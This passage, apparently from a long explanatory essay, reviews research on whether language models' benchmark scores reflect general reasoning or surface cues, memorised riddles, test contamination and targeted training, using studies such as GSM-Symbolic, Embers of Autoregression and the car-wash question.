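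Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.7 on the new one. The models with the highest old scores lost the least on the new tests. They should have lost the most if developers had merely tuned them to the old pictures. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

Language models are at greater risk than image classifiers, because they may have been trained on the test questions and answers, whereas developers of image classifiers normally kept test pictures out of training. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Hardt's view that rankings are less stable on modern collections of language tasks than they were on ImageNet. Hardt's example is that adding weak models to a leaderboard can reorder the others, but this has more to do with how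 the leaderboard combines tests than with leaked questions.

Large differences between models mostly remain in recent comparisons that use altered tasks. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 75.8%. On versions with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi still led, 68.0% to 62.5%. On Chen and colleagues' disguised tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed far ahead of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which swapped places but had been only two points apart. But Baidu's model originally led the other three by about five points, and a leak as large as the one in its training data could account for that entire lead.

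## Whether models use surface cues instead of the intended reasoning

Models from 2023 and 2024 often gave answers that fit a question's appearance but not its content. In the newer models tested, changing names or symbols lowers scores by between 0 and about 11 percentage points. Wording that suggests a wrong answer seems to lower them much more.

### How a shortcut gets into a test

In a test of language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. People write thousands of these pairs and repeat the same patterns. If most pairs with "all" in the first sentence have the answer "implies", a model can score well by looking for "all" and ignoring what the sentences mean. Fodor cites an analysis of BERT, an early family of language models, which found that the models relied mostly on words such as "all" and "some".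 Their performance broke down on questions where those words didn't indicate the answer.

Training strengthens a model's reliance on whatever predicts the right answer, whether that is the meaning of the text or a writer's habit. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes the same effect in a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions.

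Some supposed shortcuts are harder to interpret. Language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. In a follow-up, models trained on articles with the letters in reverse order did slightly better still. Fodor infers that the models don't use the features of a text that people use. But reversed text contains the same information, so a model could learn to read it much as it learns any other language.

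### What a fall in score can mean

Suppose a model solves 70% of the questions by the intended method and another 20% only by using a cue, for a score of 90%. If a perturbation test removes the cue, the score should fall to 70%, plus any lucky guesses.

The score could fall by the same amount for other reasons. The change might make a fifth of the questions too hard for the model, perhaps because the new numbers are larger. Or it might make them ambiguous, so that the model gives a sensible answer to a reading the tester didn't intend.

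As with the feathers question, the wrong answers help to separate these explanations, because a cue leads to one particular mistake. Testing people on the altered questions helps to show whether the questions are harder or unclear. If a model's score doesn't fall, that is good evidence that it wasn't relying on the cue the testers removed, but it may still be using another.

### School problems with new numbers and extra details

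In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that kept the story and the steps but left blanks for names and numbers. Software filled in each template 50 ways, producing 5,000 new problems. The researchers tested 25 models on these, with eight solved examples before each question. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that looks relevant but isn't.

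| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results with new names and numbers weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-mini's rose. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers, but new numbers could also make the arithmetic harder.

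Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models. They allowed for the fact that variants of the same problem tend to be about equally hard, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought unimportant. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for it, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Another model, Phi-2, stopped showing the drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic.

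The 12 non-significant results don't rule out a drop in those models, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. Of the original 25 models, 21 did better on the old problems, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests because all the models were tested on the same 100 problems. If those problems were slightly easier, most of the models would have done worse on the new ones.

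The drops in the last column are far too large to be chance, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest them. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the smaller Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. We would expect this from a shortcut, since both models made the same mistake and the irrelevant number explains it. Adding eight solved variants of the same problem before the question made little difference for several models.

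Other items are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donations don't change the prices, so the answer is $60, and o1-preview's answer of $39 was wrong. But the "if" makes the donations seem relevant, and school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect the scores of a child who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only names change, but they didn't test any children. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the fall in scores is specific to models.

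The table also counts against Chollet's claim in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that scaling up models had brought no progress on their sensitivity to phrasing. The stronger models' scores fell much less under every kind of change. Irrelevant details still lowered their scores substantially, by about 15 points even for o1-preview.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Another way to look for shortcuts is to compare tasks that are equally hard but not equally common on the web. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Both models were much more accurate at joining the first letters of a list of words than the second letters, with GPT-4 scoring 76% on first letters and 3% on second letters. GPT-4 also converted Celsius to Fahrenheit correctly in 33% of cases, which requires multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but got none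 right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. With numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. So the frequency of the task explains the results better than the difficulty of sorting in reverse does.

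The same experiments can be used to check Chollet's claim about the Caesar cipher. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that the cipher is useful because larger shifts take more steps, while the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13, so common shifts aren't always easy. McCoy and colleagues told the models the shift, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 sentences.

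| Shift | GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* | Chollet in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | |
| 3 | 76% | Models succeed |
| 5 | Under 3% | Models succeed |
| 9 | Under 3% | Models fail (to Patel) |
| 13 | About 50% | Models fail (at AGI-24) |

Chollet was right that success at shift ciphers depended on which shifts were common, but he was wrong about 5 and 13, because 13 is common online and 5 isn't. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's actual training data may have had a different mix of shifts.

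The failures were often fluent. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | cipher text) ∝ *P*(cipher text | answer) × *P*(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common that answer is in ordinary text. Someone who decodes each letter correctly has only one answer that fits, so the second term doesn't matter. A model that is unsure of the letters has several candidates and will tend to choose a common one. Suppose the letters fit the unusual name "Annathon" ten times as well as "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 50 times as likely in ordinary text. The model should favour "Annabeth" by five to one, and GPT-4 did make this substitution.

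To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of those with unlikely words in shuffled order. The researchers concluded only that rare sentences and shifts are harder for models to decode, not that models can't decode them. They mostly asked for an answer without written steps.

Writing out the steps made a large difference. Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o in December 2024 for *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* and let it answer freely. It wrote out the letter substitutions before decoding, and it decoded all 25 English texts with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. So within months of Chollet's talk, a model without special training for reasoning could handle shifts that he had treated as out of reach.

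GPT-4o decoded only 28% to 40% of texts made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised coded forms of English words. With English texts, a model might also correct a wrong letter by guessing the word, as a person would. GPT-4o also had trouble applying rules that it could state correctly. When asked for a table of letter substitutions along with the answer, it almost always gave a correct table, but with a shift of 9 it correctly encoded or decoded only 2% of the English texts.

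### Tasks that contradict a familiar rule

A counterfactual task asks a model to follow a rule that differs from the usual one. For example, the programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, but in a 2023 study Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what programs would do if Python numbered them from 1. Models reliably did worse on such tasks than on the normal versions, according to McCoy and colleagues' summary of the study.

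The models' drop in performance under the new rule shows that their skill was partly tied to the usual rule. They may still have had a general method, because an experienced Python programmer would probably make more mistakes under the new rule too. Comparing the size of the models' drop with a person's would give better evidence than the drop alone.

Reasoning models narrowed the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the *Embers* tasks to o1-preview. It made acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. The gap reappeared on harder material. For example, when every word in a list began with the same letter, the model sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning for some rare tasks than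 for common ones, even when it got them right.

The effect of unlikely answers didn't shrink in the same way. On the cipher, o1-preview scored 92% when the answer was ordinary text and 47% when it was very unlikely text, a gap of 45 points. GPT-4 scored much lower on both kinds of text, but its gap was smaller, at 38 points.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

Scores can't show which rule a model used if two rules give the same answer. Mitchell's group therefore asked models to state their rules (Beger, Yi and colleagues, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles similar to ARC but organised around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each model gave a completed grid and a rule in words, and the researchers judged whether the rule expressed the idea the puzzle's designer intended.

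When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but the models' rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. If a puzzle's intended rule were "keep the largest shape" and that shape were blue in every example, "keep the blue shape" would give the right grid without using the concept of size. When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply, yet many of their rules were right and they failed to apply them. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to abstract.

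A stated rule is still indirect evidence, because a person's or model's explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer. A more direct test would add a new grid on which the two rules give different answers, such as one where the largest shape is red.

### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length the researchers could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved none of the larger ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room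 for more. They still failed on the larger puzzles when they were given the solution method.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of these failures came from the test. Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs requires 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote one. Another puzzle, River Crossing, involves moving pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers marked models wrong for not solving it.

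The objection about River Crossing is decisive for those items, but output limits explain only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) found that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. Eight discs need only 255 moves, which fit easily into an answer.

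However, accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will finish 255 moves without an error 77% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time and 32,767 moves almost never. People without pen and paper would fail in a similar way. The Hanoi results are better evidence of unreliable execution than of a shortcut. They also count against Chollet's claim that only familiarity matters, since the puzzle and its solution are widely available online and models still did worse as the puzzle got longer.

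### Models of 2025 and 2026

Mitchell's essay of June 2026 uses the kiwi problem as an example of brittleness, but that experiment tested models from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models suggest that harmless changes affect them less. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced letters such as R and S with invented words such as "Blorp" and "Wump" in 30 logic problems. GPT-5.2 then solved 22 problems instead of 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10 instead of 12. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a modest effect, but neither model was relying heavily on the usual letters. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11 points in Chen and colleagues' disguised software projects, but names in a real program carry useful information.

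Misleading content is a harder test. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models 48 cases in which the best answer satisfies 23 of 24 constraints and a close rival satisfies 22. GPT-5.6 Terra found the best answer in 73% of cases in formal notation and 60% when the same cases were described in neutral biological terms. When the biology favoured one answer, presumably the wrong one, it succeeded in only 27%. Timeouts and invalid replies counted as failures, so not every failure means the model chose the rival, but the 33-point difference between the two biological versions is still large.

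People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call belief bias. They accept a bad argument more readily when its conclusion sounds true. Without human scores on the same 48 cases, nobody can say whether Terra is more easily misled than a biologist.

In a viral question, users ask chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, chatbots frequently advise walking. A short distance is a good cue for most questions about whether to drive, but here it leads to the wrong answer because the car has to be at the car wash. Viral examples don't establish a failure rate, though, and people share failures more than successes. To measure how far models have improved since 2024, researchers would need to test both current models and people on the old problems with irrelevant details and on new problems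 of the same kind.

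## Whether targeted human training generalises

Training a model on one kind of task usually improves its performance on new tasks of that kind, and sometimes on other kinds too, especially when the training material is varied. Some famous fixes look as brittle as Chollet said, but some models also passed a trick question before anyone had time to add a fix for it.

How far a fix generalises depends on what the model learned from it. Suppose a developer wants a model to say that "strawberry" contains three r's. Annotators could train it on that question alone, or write thousands of letter-counting examples to teach that type of task. They could also train it to write out any word letter by letter before answering a question about spelling, a general method that also helps with anagrams. The model would answer "three" after any of these fixes, so distinguishing them requires other questions.

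| What the model learned | r's in "strawberrry" | Letters in other words | Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Still says three | No better | No better |
| One type of task | Says four | Better | No better |
| A general method | Says four | Better | Better |

### How developers find failures and buy practice

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of this work in 2022, when they described how they made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They collected requests that customers had sent to earlier models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to some 13,000 requests and ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000. People then preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer can also see from customers' requests where a model fails, which is how the cycle of fixes Chollet described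 would begin.

The work has since become an industry. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which sells annotated data and makes benchmarks. In October, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, said it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them a total of over $1.5 million a day. Mercor alone has more contractors than Chollet's 2024 estimate for the whole field, but he was counting full-time workers, and many contractors work only a few hours a week.

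Developers also buy or build practice environments. Each has a task, the tools for doing it and a program that checks the result, so a model can learn by trial and error. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he had heard every company has teams producing new environments.

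*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 practice tasks for models that act as agents. The paper compares every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near copies and paraphrases. This is a sensible precaution against contamination, but it doesn't rule out training on the test task, because command-line exercises are good preparation for a command-line benchmark even if none of them is a copy.

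Developers don't publish lists of the failures they have fixed, the examples they used for each fix, or the share of their training environments that resemble well-known benchmarks. Outsiders therefore have to test a model on new questions to infer what it learned.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Around 2024, language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) traces the error to models receiving text as tokens rather than separate letters. A model therefore has to have learned a word's spelling from other text.

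*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the plain question correctly, but small changes to it still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini, for example, made an error when the question misspelt the word with an extra r and included a confusing remark in brackets. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this exact question. The researchers selected these failures from a few attempts to trip the models up, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, but the failures are what we would expect if developers had fixed only one question.

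There is also evidence of a broader fix. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues asked models to count how often a given letter occurred in a whole paragraph, with five attempts at each of 20 paragraphs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got every paragraph right at least once, whether the paragraphs were short or long. It could not have done this by memorising the answer for one word. None of the other six models succeeded on more than 30% of the paragraphs. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, succeeded on at most 5%, so training a model to reason at length doesn't automatically teach it to count letters.

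Some models had no fix for letter counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on a letter-counting test. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same count, usually one, for almost every word. These models are older and mostly small, but they show that publicity about a failure doesn't lead every developer to fix it.

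### Riddles with the trick removed

If annotators had fixed only the steel-and-feathers question and the altered Monty Hall problem, as Chollet claimed, models should still fail other well-known riddles when someone changes the details. Several groups have written such riddles. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), started in May 2024, is one of the earliest collections.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with details changed so that the old answer is no longer correct. It tested 11 models released by May 2025. The best models solved almost all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the stock solution. Among five smaller open models, the best gave 74 correct answers and the worst 33.

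Malek and colleagues tested whether models could solve altered puzzles when nothing in the wording pointed to the originals. In one famous puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. They then wrote a version of the altered puzzle with the same logic, but about fans of three football clubs.

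They simplified 97 puzzles like this and moved 64 of them to a new setting. Every model they tested, including reasoning models, did better in the new setting than on the simplified puzzles that still looked like the famous ones. So the models could often solve the easy problem, but its resemblance to the original made them more likely to fail.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes human scores, which most such studies lack. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

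| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Memorisation explains part of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general skill at riddles would not explain why reciting the original predicts failure on the altered version.

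The models had to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used its extended reasoning mode, which made the test harder for them. Asking how something ordinary "is possible" also suggests a trick, and this misled most models more than it misled the people tested. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly. Even if it solved every original riddle, it must have solved about 82% of the altered ones, slightly more than the people did. A model can evidently learn to check whether a riddle has a trick, and annotators are unlikely to have taught it each of these 30 variants separately.

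### The car wash

The car-wash question is a better case history because people began testing it at once. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), and the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

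Four days after the post, Wunderlich (2026) published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for the software company Opper. On one attempt, 11 of the 53 models correctly answered "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, 71.5% chose "drive".

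Developers can hardly have trained those five models on the question in four days, so some models could already solve it without a targeted fix. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. One of the 11 initial successes, by Perplexity's Sonar, was an accident. Its reason for driving was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Its next ten answers gave much the same argument but all recommended walking.

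In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tracked how consumer chat services answered the question from March to May 2026. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update. Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with their reasoning mode off. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. These were single attempts, which Wunderlich's results show can mislead. Still, OpenAI's models were failing the question nearly three months after it became famous, which suggests that OpenAI does not quickly fix every famous failure.

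A correct answer to the question after February could come from a targeted fix, so later researchers wrote new questions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might say "drive" only because it has learned to prefer driving. To check, they ask a second question without the hidden requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considers what the errand requires should change its answer.

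They wrote 100 such pairs on various errands, each differing by only a few words, and kept only those on which people agreed about the answers. They tested ten models, using versions available in July 2026. The table shows how often some of these models chose the option that meets the hidden requirement.

| | Requirement applies (should be 100%) | Requirement absent (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
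| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The best models score close to the human figures, which are slightly inflated because the same people's ratings decided which pairs to keep. Fixing one viral question could not achieve nearly as much. But the weakness that question exposed remains. When the hidden requirement was that an object must be at the destination, as with the car, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

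Li and colleagues also show how a fix can appear to work. On their earlier set of 500 questions, an instruction to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 careful pairs, the same instruction didn't help it spot requirements that applied and made it apply more that didn't. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), another prompt got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. Inside the longer instructions of a commercial product, that prompt worked 0 times out of 20 in one version and 6 in another. Both fixes changed the instructions rather than the model, but a developer who tests a training fix on one question could be misled in the same way.

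Models score much lower on a harsher set of traps. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that make no practical sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model on Li and colleagues' pairs, scored 14.4%.

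Part of the difference arises because Wu and colleagues rewrote each question until a strong model got it wrong, so their scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The tasks also differed, since Li and colleagues offered two actions, one of them right, while Wu and colleagues expected the model to object without being asked. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the same facts without the misleading request, the models often answered correctly. A developer who wants to repair this failure therefore needs to train the model to check requests routinely, since it mostly has the facts already.

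### Giving every model the same practice

Riddles are a small part of what developers train for. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much preparation contributes to scores on two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They did not treat such preparation as cheating. They thought nobody could prevent or reliably detect it, and proposed giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores.

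They took 56 models that had been through pre-training only, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report mixing question-and-answer material into pre-training or choosing their data by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing, the researchers fitted

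accuracy = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the pre-training compute, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *α* is how steeply they rise after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is how much higher newer models score than older models with the same pre-training compute.

They then trained all 56 models on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.

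| | Newer models' lead before practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, and some went from chance-level scores to well above chance. The most likely reason is that the newer models had already had similar practice.

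Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by reproducing the newer models' lead using only older models. They gave copies of the older models task-specific training, and the copies then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When they gave both groups further training of this kind, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Leaked questions could also have given the newer models a lead on MMLU, so the researchers changed the test's format. In the usual version, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester records which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With this format, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. If they had memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept at least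 some of that lead.

Newer and older models did about equally well in the format without letters on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Switching to lettered answers gave the newer models leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points. Practice on the material for MMLU removed most of both leads. So the models had learned something that carried over to tests on other subjects, but it was largely how to answer multiple-choice questions.

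The GSM8K experiment shows that the newer models' advantage was easy to reproduce, but not that it was only familiarity with the test. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have learned some mathematics, and equal practice would remove a newer model's lead even if that lead reflected real skill.

Equal practice also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023. The improvement in scores for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored at about the level of random guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of computing.

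The "emergence" in the title is the tendency of models to score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. On MMLU, the older models began to improve at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pre-training. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Smaller models had apparently learned some of the material but couldn't answer questions about it in MMLU's format.

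These findings support Chollet's view that a developer can raise a score through practice, but they also support the opposing view that scores reflect a general capability. Once every model had the same practice, the amount of computing used in pre-training accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. Nobody chose that amount to suit either test. Larger pre-training runs improved both exam knowledge and school mathematics, as we would expect if models gain a general capability from them.

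The results were similar on five harder benchmarks and with 36 models that had already been post-trained. But all of these models predate today's reasoning models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models because it requires retraining them.

### When practice spreads to other tasks

The best early evidence that human-made training data can teach something general comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote about 60 existing datasets this way and grouped them by type of task, such as translation and language inference. To test the model on one type, they trained it only on the others. The model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompts included solved examples. Training FLAN on more types of task improved its results on the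 types left out of its training.

The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar types of task. Wei and colleagues suggested that the practised tasks had used up the small models' capacity. The same annotators' examples can therefore teach a large model skills that carry over to unfamiliar types of task, while a small model improves only on the tasks it practised.

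Ouyang and colleagues found similar generalisation in InstructGPT, which could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in the contractors' examples. This is hard to explain as a collection of separate fixes. However, GPT-3's pre-training data already included other languages and code, so the contractors may have taught the model only to use that knowledge when asked.

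Reinforcement learning seems to generalise further than imitation. In 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Learning by trial and error improved the models' performance under the new rule, while learning by copying correct solutions made it worse.

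The same year, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, while imitation often made it worse at them.

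Chuxuan Hu and colleagues reported less encouraging results for reinforcement learning in another 2025 study. They compared existing models with their earlier versions and also trained models themselves, each on a single subject. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to the training material, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish when a task needed a different kind of reasoning.

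In these studies, training improved models beyond the specific answers they were taught, but how far depended on the kind of training. Copying solutions to a single task, the method closest to the fixes Chollet described, generalised least. Varied tasks and trial and error both helped models generalise. The studies used open models much weaker than today's best, and FLAN's gains depended on model size, so the best models may generalise more.

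### Sutskever's two students

In an interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed why the models of late 2025 did very well on hard tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a model that fixes a programming error but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

One explanation he considered is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, but he spent longer on how developers choose training tasks. Pre-training uses all the text available, so nobody has to choose. Reinforcement learning requires developers to pick tasks, and because they want good results on launch day, they take ideas from the benchmarks. If what models learn this way doesn't carry over well to other work, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

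Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more so, since developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more.

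The second student would also score higher on Chollet's measure of intelligence, having needed much less practice. The analogy shows why a score means less after heavy preparation, but not that the preparation did harm or that the first student learned nothing useful in 10,000 hours. Sutskever's explanation also depends on both of its parts, because if skills spread easily from one task to another, it would hardly matter that developers had taken their ideas from benchmarks.

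Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results support the part about preparation, at least for older models. The evidence on how well skills spread is mixed. Sutskever offered no measurements of his own and based his view on a comparison with people. A 15-year-old, he said, has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes models make.

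Patel suggested that developers could widen the range of practice, so that a model learns to design good applications as well as to win programming contests. Alternatively, they could look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. He also questioned the analogy with students, suggesting that pre-training might itself be a kind of 10,000 hours of practice, which a model gets without extra training because the material is already in the text.

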